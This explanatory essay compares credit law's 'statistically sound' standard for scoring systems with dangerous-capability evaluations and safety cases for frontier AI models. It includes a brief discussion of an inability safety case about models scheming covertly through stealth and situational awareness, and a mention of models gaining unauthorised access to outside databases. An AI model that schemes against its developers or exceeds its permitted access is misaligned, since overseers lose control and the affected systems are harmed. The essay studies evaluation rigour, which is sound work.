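# Applying credit law's "statistically sound" standard to dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

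## Credit scoring and dangerous-capability evaluations in outline

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Sometimes a company releases a model partly because it concluded from such tests that the model lacks the ability. What would make that evidence good enough in law? California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on how the largest developers manage these risks, but developers and researchers still disagree about how much a negative test result proves.

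The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 US statute, bans discrimination in lending. Under the Act and Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements it, a lender may give an applicant points for age only if its scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Judges, bank examiners and enforcement agencies have since had to work out what evidence meets this standard. The standard has no legal force over AI models, so applying it to dangerous-capability evaluations is an analogy. How useful the analogy is depends on how closely the evidence from those evaluations resembles the evidence behind credit scores.

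### How a credit score works

A lender can have a loan officer judge from the file whether an applicant will repay, or it can calculate a credit score instead. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) traces credit scoring to the late 1950s, when large retail stores and finance companies began using it. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers used it.

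The builder of a scoring system starts with records of past borrowers who resemble the people the lender expects to serve, and labels those who repaid "goods" and those who defaulted "bads". Bads are scarce because most people repay, and a traditional rule of thumb is to collect at least 1,500 of them. The builder then looks for facts recorded before the outcome that separate the two groups, such as late payments, the length of the credit history, or the share of available credit in use. A typical model keeps eight to fifteen of these characteristics and assigns points to each possible answer. In an invented example, a borrower using less than half of her credit limit might get 40 points and one using more than 90 percent of it might get 10. Her score is the sum of her points over all the characteristics.

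The points usually come from a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of repayment (goods divided by bads) as a sum of contributions, one from each characteristic. Adding points therefore multiplies the odds. If a lender scales its scores so that 20 extra points double the odds, 40 extra points quadruple them.

The lender, not the scoring formula, sets the cut-off score below which it refuses a loan. It can choose sensibly because it knows roughly how often people with each score have defaulted in the past. The Federal Reserve reproduced figures from Fair Isaac, the company behind the widely used FICO score. About 40 percent of new accounts opened by people scoring below 520 went bad, meaning that a payment was at least ninety days late or something worse happened, such as bankruptcy. For people scoring 760 or more, the share was under 1 percent. A score of 500 places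 a person in a group whose default rate the lender has measured. It does not show that this particular person will default, and most people with that score did not.

The statistically sound standard governs only the scoring of age in credit scoring systems. Regulation B forbids lenders to score race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, however well they might predict creditworthiness. *Credit scoring*, Sandra Braunstein's (2010) testimony to Congress as the Federal Reserve's director of consumer affairs, explains that a system may score age if it rests on data comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants, serves a legitimate business purpose, uses accepted statistical methods, and is periodically revalidated to check that it still predicts creditworthiness. Regulation B classes any system that falls short as "judgmental", and a lender using a judgmental system may consider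 age only as it bears on some other element of creditworthiness. Braunstein told Congress that few lenders score age in practice, but that examiners and lenders treat the standard as a useful benchmark for scoring systems that leave age out.

### Tests, thresholds and safety cases

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Whether the model would help when asked is a separate question of propensity, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the name "safety eval" for tests of that.

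In a cybersecurity "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The model's score is the share of flags it captures. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one such exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later.

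A percentage of flags means little until someone decides how much ability is too much. Developers do this in safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and attach precautions to them. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it requires safeguards for a model that reaches "Critical" even during development. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

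These thresholds are written in words, but tests produce numbers, so a developer needs an argument connecting the two. Engineers call this argument a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on their use for AI. The standard definition is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The operating environment matters because a model that is safe behind a company's monitored chat service may be unsafe once thieves have copied it.

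The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot cause the harm, so nobody needs to show that it is well behaved or well guarded. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), written at Britain's AI Security Institute, provides a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. In rough outline, the developer lists the routes by which an attacker could do severe damage with the model's help. It then picks proxy tasks, which stand in for the hard steps on each route, and tests the model on them with the best tools and prompting it can devise. If the model fails, the developer concludes that an attacker could not get the necessary help from it. This conclusion does not hold if the list omitted a route, the tasks were poor stand-ins, or the model would have succeeded with better tools.

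Google DeepMind has made an inability argument about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out the argument's two premises. The first is that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own position and surroundings, to cause severe harm by scheming. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, as Google DeepMind argued. If both premises are true, it necessarily follows that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. The first premise is based on published research and the developer's own analysis of threats, while the second is supported by proxy tasks. If a model could do severe harm with stealth alone, even a perfect test of situational awareness would not show that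 it was unable to do so.

Inability arguments are becoming harder to make for frontier models. OpenAI rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a new model, Astra, and on September 1 *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The developer of such a model cannot argue that it lacks dangerous cyber capabilities and has to argue from safeguards instead. Elsewhere, the inability claim is still used as one part of a larger case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) opens its argument about misaligned models with the claim that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and follows it with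 seven other claims, mostly about how the models are likely to behave and how the company would limit the damage.

Nobody has fixed how strong a safety case must be. OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. It also concedes in its policy that it cannot specify in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is. Judging whether a model has passed a threshold can be closer to a loan officer's reading of a file than to a credit score. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that ruling out a threshold for automated AI research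 had become increasingly difficult and now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Samples, errors and validity

A population is everything a claim covers, and a sample is the part somebody examined. For a lender, the population is the people who will apply, and the sample is past borrowers. An evaluator usually has one model and samples tasks, so the population is everything an attacker might attempt with that model, which is much harder to sample than loan applicants. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the example of a model that correctly answers 60 percent of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. It will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but attackers do not take their tasks from that set.

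A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a result. If the set in that example held 100 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 50 to 70 percent; with 1,000 questions, it would run from about 57 to 63 percent. Intervals computed this way over many samples would contain the true rate about 95 percent of the time. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were selected, so even a very narrow one does not show that the questions resemble an attack.

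Validation means checking a measure on data that played no part in building it. Lenders do this with a holdout sample, which is a portion of the original records that the builder sets aside. The sample can reveal whether a formula has fit chance patterns in the records used to build it. A common yardstick is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap, across all possible scores, between the share of bads and the share of goods at or below that score. If 70 percent of bads but only 25 percent of goods fall at or below 600, the gap at that score is 45 points. A statistic of zero would mean the score doesn't separate the groups at all, and 100 would mean it separates them perfectly. AI evaluators face a related danger when test questions leak into a model's training data, because the model may then be reproducing memorized answers.

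Any test for danger can make two kinds of error. A false positive flags a danger that isn't there, as when a lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid, or a model appears to have a harmful ability that it lacks. A false negative misses a real danger, as when a lender approves a borrower who then defaults, or an evaluator overlooks a harmful ability. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If Fair Isaac's figures held for a lender that refused everyone scoring below 520, the lender would turn away roughly three people who would have avoided serious trouble for every two who would not. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests that developers may reasonably lean towards more testing, since missing a harmful ability is worse than running an unnecessary test. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers, so this suggestion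 goes against its members' convenience.

False negatives are the weak point of every inability argument, because a model may fail a test of something it can do. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools and further training, and it can change results greatly. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test on which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5 percent of a certain class of software flaws. Other researchers gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

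The example does not fully support that conclusion, since it shows a weak first test that a more thorough evaluator could have improved on. They also acknowledge that, for misuse by people, the evaluator only needs to get more out of the model than an attacker could. That condition is demanding but clear, and it is easier to meet against amateurs than against a state. A result that meets it can become outdated as tools improve after a model's release, which is why the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might treat results as valid only for a limited time.

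A measure is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it supports the claim people draw from it. A model might score 76 percent on every run of a capture-the-flag exercise, yet a bank could learn little from that score about whether the model could get into its network. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these exercises capture only limited aspects of real cyber threats. Validity problems extend well beyond security. For *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models, and found recurring patterns in what the tests measured and how they were scored that undermined the claims based on them.

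Validity also depends on whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct, which is the first question in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations. A criterion is an observable outcome that can be compared with the test, as lenders compare credit scores with defaults. A construct is an abstract quality, such as reasoning ability, that nobody can observe directly, so the evaluator has to break it into measurable parts and justify that breakdown. The ability to help a novice cause a catastrophe has a criterion in principle, but that criterion is an event everyone is trying to prevent, so in practice evaluators have to treat the ability as a construct.

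### Outcome data

The main difference between the two fields is that lenders observe thousands of defaults, while evaluators have almost no record of the catastrophes they want to prevent. When Congress asked the Federal Reserve to check how credit scores performed across different groups of people, its staff compared the credit records of more than 300,000 people in June 2003 with the same people's records in December 2004. In every major demographic group, people with higher scores defaulted less. Nobody can run a similar study on a test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons, because there is no large set of attacks to compare with the test scores of the models that assisted them.

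Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, note that models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such incidents can show that a developer underestimated a model's capabilities. But they cannot yield an error rate, because they are few and varied, and because safeguards and luck also affect whether a capable model does damage. A year without incidents after release is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked dangerous capabilities.

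Evaluators can approximate the missing outcome by having novices attempt a harmless version of the steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and counting how many succeed. The Frontier Model Forum proposes using such simulations, where they exist, to calibrate cheaper tests. A simulation is still a proxy, so evaluators must argue that its results carry over to a real attack. A lender doesn't need to make that argument, because the defaults in its holdout sample are real. If read literally, a rule that requires a comparison of good and bad outcomes would reject every test for catastrophic capability, however careful.

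## The Regulation B definition and its four requirements

Regulation B's definition of a statistically sound system has four requirements. One is a comparison of good and bad outcomes. The others concern the system's purpose, the statistical methods used to develop it, and later checks that it still works. The Federal Reserve wrote these requirements after Congress used the phrase "demonstrably and statistically sound" in an exception for age and left the agency to define it.

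### The statutory exception for age

The original Act covered only sex and marital status. In March 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. According to a White House memo on the bill (1976, Gerald R. Ford Library), lenders could still consider age and a few other facts provided they did not use them in a "biased, unscientific, and arbitrary manner".

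The exception, at 15 U.S.C. 1691(b)(3) (U.S. Code, 2010), lets a lender use "any empirically derived credit system which considers age" if the system is demonstrably and statistically sound under the regulations. The system may not assign a negative factor or value to the age of an elderly applicant. Congress did not define "elderly" or "negative factor or value". The *Annual Report to Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1977) explains that the Federal Reserve defined "elderly" as 62 or older because 62 was the earliest age at which Social Security paid retirement benefits.

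Suppose a lender's scorecard gives 5 points to applicants aged 18 to 29, 12 points to those aged 30 to 44, and 20 points to those aged 45 to 61. The lender must then give at least 20 points to everyone aged 62 or over, even if its records justify only 15. If its records justify 25, it must give at least 25, because Regulation B also treats as negative any value less favourable to the elderly than the lender's experience warrants. The exception does not stop the lender from scoring a 25-year-old below a 50-year-old, a freedom it gains by meeting the standard.

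The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, moved responsibility for the regulation to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2011. The Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) republished the rule as Part 1002 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, without adding substantive obligations. The Federal Reserve keeps its own version, Part 202, for certain car dealers outside the Bureau's authority. Both versions define a statistically sound system in paragraph 2(p).

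### What the definition requires

Regulation B starts with credit scoring systems in general. Such a system evaluates applicants "mechanically, based on key attributes" of the applicant and the transaction, and its result helps decide whether the applicant counts as creditworthy. The lender may look at other information as well. To qualify as statistically sound under the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a scoring system must meet these requirements:

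1. Its data come from comparing past applicants who were creditworthy with past applicants who were not, all of whom applied "within a reasonable preceding period of time". The builder may use samples or the whole population of applicants.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness with respect to the legitimate business interests of the lender using it, which include keeping down bad debts and operating expenses.
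3. The builder has developed and validated it "using accepted statistical principles and methodology".
4. The lender periodically revalidates it by appropriate statistical methods and adjusts it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability.

Regulation B's definition sets no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum sample size, a maximum error rate or an interval between revalidations. Anyone judging whether a particular scorecard passes has to look outside the regulation, at what competent statisticians do.

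The "reasonable preceding period" must be far enough in the past for the records to show who defaulted, but recent enough that the borrowers resemble current applicants. For example, a lender whose borrowers typically get into trouble in their second year cannot build its system on last year's loans, because most of the defaults will not have happened yet.

Under the purpose requirement, the system must be designed to evaluate creditworthiness for a particular lender. A formula that predicts who will answer an advertisement would not qualify, however statistically sound, because it does not evaluate whether anyone will repay. Because the requirement refers to the lender's business interests, the lender may decide how much risk to accept, but it must still validate the system properly under the separate methods requirement.

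### What happens when a system fails

Regulation B treats a scoring system that fails any of the four requirements as a judgmental system, even if it is fully automated. Failing a requirement does not make the system illegal. As BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* points out, a lender whose system ignores age can automate its decisions without meeting the definition.

If a bank that scores applicants' age finds that its scorecard no longer predicts default, it can either repair the scorecard or remove the age points and keep using the rest. Continuing to score age in a system that fails to predict default would be discrimination on a prohibited basis, for which applicants can sue. The 1976 amendments raised the ceiling on punitive damages in a class action from $100,000 to $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. They also let the Attorney General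 sue over a pattern of discrimination.

Under a judgmental system, lenders may still consider age in limited ways. A loan officer considering a ten-year loan to a 64-year-old may ask whether the applicant's income will continue after retirement, because the likely continuation of income is a pertinent element of creditworthiness, but may not mark the applicant down simply for being 64. Lenders may favour elderly applicants under either kind of system.

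A lender doesn't need prior approval to use a scoring system. It decides for itself whether the system qualifies, though an examiner or a court may later disagree. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes official comments on Regulation B, and a lender that follows them in good faith has a defence against civil liability. A similar AI rule would determine whether a developer may rely on a test result, but not whether the developer may release the model for some other reason.

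A lender that meets the standard can still use statistics unlawfully. Regulation B bans scoring race, sex and similar traits, and since 1975 it has also barred lenders from using statistics on how likely women are to leave work to bear or raise children, even if those statistics are accurate. A lender can bring age in less directly by using separate scorecards for younger and older applicants, a practice that led to a 2012 order against American Express. A good scorecard also did not automatically protect a lender from the effects test, which the Bureau removed from Regulation B in 2026.

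The Federal Reserve set another such limit in 1982, in an official interpretation about protected income, which includes alimony, child support, public assistance, retirement benefits and earnings from part-time work. A lender that considers protected income has to evaluate it individually and may not rely on aggregate statistics. Even if a lender's records show that people living on alimony default more often than people living on wages, it may not deduct points from every applicant who receives alimony. It has to check whether each applicant's payments arrive regularly and are likely to continue.

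The interpretation seems inconsistent with the rest of the standard, since all credit scoring judges individuals by what happened to other people. The Federal Reserve accepted that method in general but rejected it for one kind of evidence, where an unfair generalisation would harm people the Act was meant to protect. Credit law treats whether a system predicts well as a separate question from whether a lender may act on the prediction.

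### How the wording changed

At a preliminary hearing in April 1976, the Federal Reserve asked witnesses how to tell whether a scoring system was statistically sound. It published a draft rule in July, heard 33 witnesses in August and received more than 600 written comments. After a second draft in November and more than 500 further comments, it announced the final rule on December 29. The rule took effect on March 23, 1977.

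The July draft, reproduced in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976), reads much more like instructions to a statistician than the current text does. If the builder did not use the complete file of past applicants, it had to draw a sample by generally accepted procedures, such as selecting files purely at random or dividing them into groups and selecting at random from each. The builder then had to weight the groups to match their shares of all applicants. Without weights, a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected applicants would misrepresent the applicants of a lender that accepts nine in ten.

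Where appropriate, the sample also had to include people the lender had rejected. Suppose a lender has nearly always refused people with less than a year in their current job. Its repayment records for this group cover only the few it accepted as exceptions, who probably had something else in their favour, such as large savings. If the builder studies only those few, a short time in a job will look safer than it is. Including rejected applicants is difficult because they never received loans, so the builder has to estimate whether they would have repaid. The current text still refers to "applicants" rather than borrowers, but contains no instruction about rejected applicants.

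The July draft required builders to validate the system on data that had played no part in building it. A builder who worked from a sample had to test the system on a separate sample, and one who used the complete file had to keep some of it out of both "hypothesis testing and statistical estimation". The reference to hypothesis testing matters because a builder can spoil a holdout without fitting the formula to it. If she checks forty possible characteristics against the holdout and keeps the ones that look best, the holdout has influenced the choice of formula and no longer provides an independent check.

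The draft also required the points assigned to each predictive variable to have a statistically significant relation to credit risk. The final rule of 1977 instead required the system as a whole, on validation, to separate creditworthy from noncreditworthy applicants "at a statistically significant rate". A system could therefore qualify even if one of its variables added little, as long as the total score separated the groups.

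The treatment of elderly applicants also changed. The July draft would have required lenders to give a 70-year-old at least as many age points as the most favoured group of any age, including people in their sixties. The adopted definition compares elderly applicants only with the most favoured group under 62. A lender may therefore give 75-year-olds fewer age points than 65-year-olds without breaking that part of the rule, provided its experience warrants the difference and both get at least as many as the most favoured group under 62.

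In 1985 the Federal Reserve revised the definition again to let decision trees qualify. Earlier versions described systems that worked primarily by assigning points or comparable weights. A decision tree doesn't add up points. It sorts applicants by a series of questions, such as whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year and, if not, whether she is using more than half of her available credit. Each path ends in a group with its own measured default rate. The word "mechanically" in the current definition covers both designs.

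The current text requires accepted methods but no longer mentions a statistically significant rate or any other result those methods must produce. This change relaxed the standard little, if at all, because statistical significance had never been a demanding test of whether a scorecard was any good.

### Why a significant difference can be useless

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. By convention, "rarely" usually means less than 5 percent of the time. To apply this to a cut-off score, a statistician can compare the share of repayers who pass the cut-off, p₁, with the share of defaulters who pass it, p₂. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and p is the share of everyone who passes, the test statistic is

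z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

The denominator is the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the cut-off had no connection with repayment. A z above about 2 or below about −2 is statistically significant at the conventional level.

Suppose a lender tests its scorecard on a holdout sample of 1,000 people who repaid and 100 who defaulted. The cut-off passes 800 repayers (80 percent) and 30 defaulters (30 percent), so defaulters make up 9.1 percent of the whole sample but only 3.6 percent of those who pass. The gap of 50 percentage points between the pass rates is about eleven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The size of the gap is less certain because the sample has only 100 defaulters. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 41 to 59 points, and adding thousands more repayers would barely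 narrow it.

The lender still has to decide whether this is a good cut-off. With it, the lender refuses 200 people who would have repaid to avoid 70 who would have defaulted. If a repaid loan earns the lender $200 and a default costs it $2,000, refusing those 270 people leaves it $100,000 better off. If a default costs only $400, the same refusals leave it $12,000 worse off, even though the statistics are identical. In its explanation of the July 1976 draft, the Federal Reserve treated the cut-off as a matter of business judgment, which a lender could set high to reduce bad debts or low to make more loans.

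Suppose a second scorecard is tested on a much larger holdout, with 100,000 repayers and 10,000 defaulters. Its cut-off passes 61 percent of the repayers and 59 percent of the defaulters. The gap is only 2 points, but it is highly significant: z is about 3.9, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 tries. Yet the default rate among those who pass is 8.8 percent, compared with the 9.1 percent the lender could expect if it chose applicants at random. The lender would turn away 39,000 people who would have repaid and hardly improve its loan book.

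If the scorecard had produced the same percentages in the smaller holdout, z would have been about 0.4, far from significant. Under a literal reading of the 1977 wording, the scorecard would have passed with the larger sample and failed with the smaller one, even though it performed equally poorly in both.

The current wording does not clearly exclude the second scorecard either, because it sets no minimum for how far a score must separate the groups. Any minimum has to come from the profession. Accepted statistical practice arguably includes reporting the separation, for example with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, and probably no competent validator would approve a gap of 2 points. Lenders also have a reason to want more than statistical significance, because they lose money on a score that does not work. A developer eager to release a model loses nothing immediately when a test misses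 a danger.

### Systems built on other lenders' data

A new or small lender may not have enough past borrowers to build a scorecard. In 1976 the Federal Reserve explained that such a lender could use experience "borrowed" from a similarly situated lender. The current rule lets a lender obtain from somebody else either a finished system or the data for building one. The official comments confirm that the data may be pooled from several lenders.

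A borrowed scoring system must still meet all four requirements. If a lender cannot validate the system on its own credit experience during development, it must do so "when sufficient credit experience becomes available". If the system fails that validation, it is no longer statistically sound "for that creditor". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau makes each lender responsible for validating and revalidating its system on its own data. A vendor's assurance that the product works for other customers cannot replace this validation.

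The same scorecard can therefore be sound for one lender and unsound for another. A national card issuer might develop a scorecard that gives many points for steady monthly deposits, then sell it to a credit union in a fishing town. The town's crews earn most of their money in four months and repay reliably. The scorecard would rank many of them below salaried people who are no more likely to repay, so it could fail there even if it works well nationally. Each of the safety cases described earlier is similarly limited to a stated use in a stated operating environment.

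Regulation B gives no figure for how much experience is "sufficient". A lender with 2,000 finished loans and a 3 percent default rate has only 60 defaulters. If 18 of them would have passed the cut-off, the best estimate is that the cut-off passes 30 percent of defaulters, but the true share could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 40 percent. One statistician might accept this as a first validation, and another might want to wait for more data. Until it has enough data, the lender may keep using the borrowed system, and scoring applicants' age with it, although nobody has shown that the system works for that lender's customers. The lack of a deadline makes this provision the weakest point in the definition.

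### Revalidation and population stability

A scorecard can become less predictive even if no one changes it, because the lender starts advertising to different people, a recession begins, or borrowers start to use credit differently. The official comments require a lender to revalidate often enough to keep meeting "recognized professional statistical standards", but they don't set a fixed interval. In 1976 the Federal Reserve had suggested that a lender revalidate after any significant change that led it to believe its system had become significantly less predictive. That advice depends on the lender noticing the change, whereas the current comments require periodic review of performance whether or not the lender has noticed one.

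The comments give two examples of how to do the review. A lender can group its existing loans by score and calculate the delinquency rate in each group. If the system still works, delinquency should fall as scores rise. Or the lender can compare recent applicants with the population it used for validation, to see whether the mix of applicants has changed. If the analysis shows that the system's predictions of risk are no longer statistically sound, the lender must adjust it.

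Lenders often summarise the comparison of applicants in a single number, the population stability index. The lender divides the original population into score bands and records the share in each, e. It then finds the share of recent applicants in the same bands, a. For each band it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the shares, and adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e).

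A band's term is zero if its share has not changed and positive if the share has grown or shrunk, because the change and the logarithm then have the same sign. In the example below, the lender originally chose its bands so that each held a fifth of applicants.

| Score band | Share at validation | Share of recent applicants | Contribution to the index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
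| Second lowest | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| Second highest | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Highest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

The lowest band gained ten percentage points and the highest lost ten, but the highest contributes more to the total because the logarithm depends on proportional change. The highest band's share halved, while the lowest band's grew only by half.

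A common rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift that deserves investigation, and anything higher as a major shift. By that convention, a lender with an index of 0.135 should find out why more low-scoring people are applying. The convention has no legal force, because neither Regulation B nor the official comments mention any cut-offs. It also ignores sample size. With five equal bands and only 100 applicants in each of the two groups, chance alone would produce an average index of about 0.08. With 10,000 in each group, the average would be about 0.001.

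A scorecard with an index of 0.135 may still work. Suppose the default rates in the five bands, from the lowest-scoring to the highest, were 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 percent at validation and have not changed. The scorecard ranks people as well as before. But if the lender accepted everyone, its overall default rate would rise from 8 percent to about 10 percent, because more applicants now fall into the riskier bands. The lender might want to raise its cut-off or change its advertising, but it would have no reason to rebuild the scorecard.

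The opposite failure is worse. Suppose the same kinds of people keep applying, so that each band still holds 20 percent and the stability index is zero, but a recession has hit the steady earners who used to score highest. Every band now defaults at 8 percent, so the score has lost all its predictive ability, but the index does not detect this. Only the delinquency rates would reveal the problem, and the lender can't calculate them until borrowers miss payments.

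The stability index is useful because it needs no outcome data, so a lender can calculate it from last week's applications. An AI developer could similarly compare the tasks people give a model after release with the tasks in its evaluation. A large difference would be a reason to test again. A small difference would show that the evaluation still resembled ordinary use, but not whether the model could help with an attack that nobody had yet tried.

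## How courts have tested scoring systems and validation studies

Nearly fifty years after the statistically sound standard took effect, judges have said almost nothing about what it means. No widely cited decision has upheld or rejected a scorecard by applying the standard's four requirements. When the Federal Reserve revised Regulation B in 1985, it described litigation under ECOA as "quite limited". Courts have dealt more fully with the related questions of whether a scoring factor harms a protected group and whether a validation study proves what its sponsor claims. A legislature that copied the phrase into an AI law would get a definition and a body of professional practice with it, but hardly any precedent.

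### Why the case law is thin

The standard directly affects only lenders that use age in their scoring, and few do. If an applicant challenges the statistics, the lender can stop using age, so it has little reason to defend its validation work in court.

Applicants have little reason to sue either. A lender that refuses credit has to give its main reasons, but it can keep its formula, development sample and validation results private. An applicant must file a lawsuit before she can demand those, and then pay a statistician to examine them. The Act caps punitive damages in an individual's case at $10,000, and the applicant's losses from being refused a credit card may be small.

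Larger cases tend to settle, which leaves later courts no ruling to follow. Procaccini (2013) mentions multi-million-dollar class settlements by the car-lending arms of General Motors, Ford and Nissan. Government cases can also settle. The Justice Department (1980) reported that it had accused the retailer Montgomery Ward of giving rejected applicants vague or incorrect reasons, and had filed a settlement together with the complaint. Ward paid $175,000 in civil penalties and promised to stop using ZIP codes to evaluate applications, without a judge having to decide whether ZIP codes predicted who would pay.

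### ZIP codes in Cherry v. Amoco Oil

*Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co.* (1980), a dispute over ZIP codes, went to trial in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia. Amoco's computer scored applicants for its gasoline credit card on 38 factors, including income, occupation and the company's experience with earlier customers in the same ZIP code. The system rated ZIP codes from 1 to 5; a 3 had no effect, and a 1 or 2 counted against the applicant.

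Cherry, a white woman, lived in a mostly non-white part of Atlanta that Amoco had rated 1. Nobody disputed that she would have received the card if her area had been rated 3 and nothing else on her application had changed. According to an earlier ruling in the case (1979), she claimed that the ZIP factor discriminated by race and that Amoco's stated reasons for refusing her were false, misleading or too vague.

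Cherry relied on the effects test, which does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court had adopted it for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company's high school diploma requirement for certain jobs excluded far more black applicants than white ones. Judge Orinda Evans held that credit applicants could use the test too, reasoning that the Act would otherwise help only in the rare case where a lender openly gave a forbidden reason.

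Cherry's expert, a sociologist, used the 1970 census to estimate the non-white share of the population in each Atlanta ZIP code that Amoco had rated 1 or 2. He plotted those shares against Amoco's acceptance rates. Amoco tended to accept a larger share of applicants from whiter areas, and the correlation was significant.

Evans found two faults in this evidence. Acceptance depended on all 38 factors, so the pattern might have come from income or occupation rather than the ZIP ratings. The expert had also used residents in place of applicants, and Cherry had not shown that Amoco's applicants resembled their neighbours. The plot also covered only areas with low ratings, so it offered no neutral areas for comparison, a weakness Evans did not mention.

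Amoco could have settled the first point by rescoring every application on its computer with a neutral ZIP rating and counting the results that changed. The second point was harder to settle, because the law forbade most lenders to ask about race and Amoco had no racial breakdown of its applicants.

Evans then looked at the map herself. She would have considered the ZIP factor suspect if virtually all white residents had lived in neutral or high-rated areas and virtually all black residents in low-rated ones. She saw no such pattern, since most of the low-rated areas were predominantly white and their combined population was 60 percent white and 40 percent black.

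That comparison can hide a large difference. Evans also accepted that close to 70 percent of Atlanta's black residents lived in predominantly non-white areas, all of which had low ratings. Suppose the region had a million people and a quarter of them were black. Then 175,000 black residents would live in low-rated areas. If they made up 40 percent of the people there, the other 60 percent would be 262,500 white residents, or 35 percent of the region's white population. A black resident would be twice as likely as a white resident to live in a low-rated area, even though most people in those areas were white. The calculation still covers residents rather than applicants, so it would not have won Cherry's case.

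Judge Evans suggested that a better analysis would take people with high enough incomes to qualify and test whether the ratings penalised a larger share of the black people than of the others. The plaintiff did not have the data for this, and Amoco won.

As a result, Amoco never had to show that its ZIP ratings worked. Evans wrote that if Cherry had established a disparity, Amoco would have had to show that the ratings made its system "more predictive than it would be otherwise". Regulation B's definition does not require this, because it applies to the scoring system as a whole. For example, the scorecard described earlier refused 70 of 100 defaulters and 200 of 1,000 repayers. If it used ZIP ratings, and removing them only reduced the number of defaulters refused to 69, it would separate the two groups well with or without the ratings, and the difference of one defaulter could easily be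 chance. The scorecard could therefore meet the statistically sound standard but fail the test that Evans described.

### The effects test and its removal in 2026

The Federal Reserve added the effects test to Regulation B in 1977, writing that Congress had intended credit law to follow two Supreme Court decisions on employment, *Griggs* and *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*. That wording stayed almost unchanged until 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

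Under the test, the applicant must first show that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group. The lender then has to justify the practice as a legitimate business need. If the lender succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need about as well and do less harm to the group.

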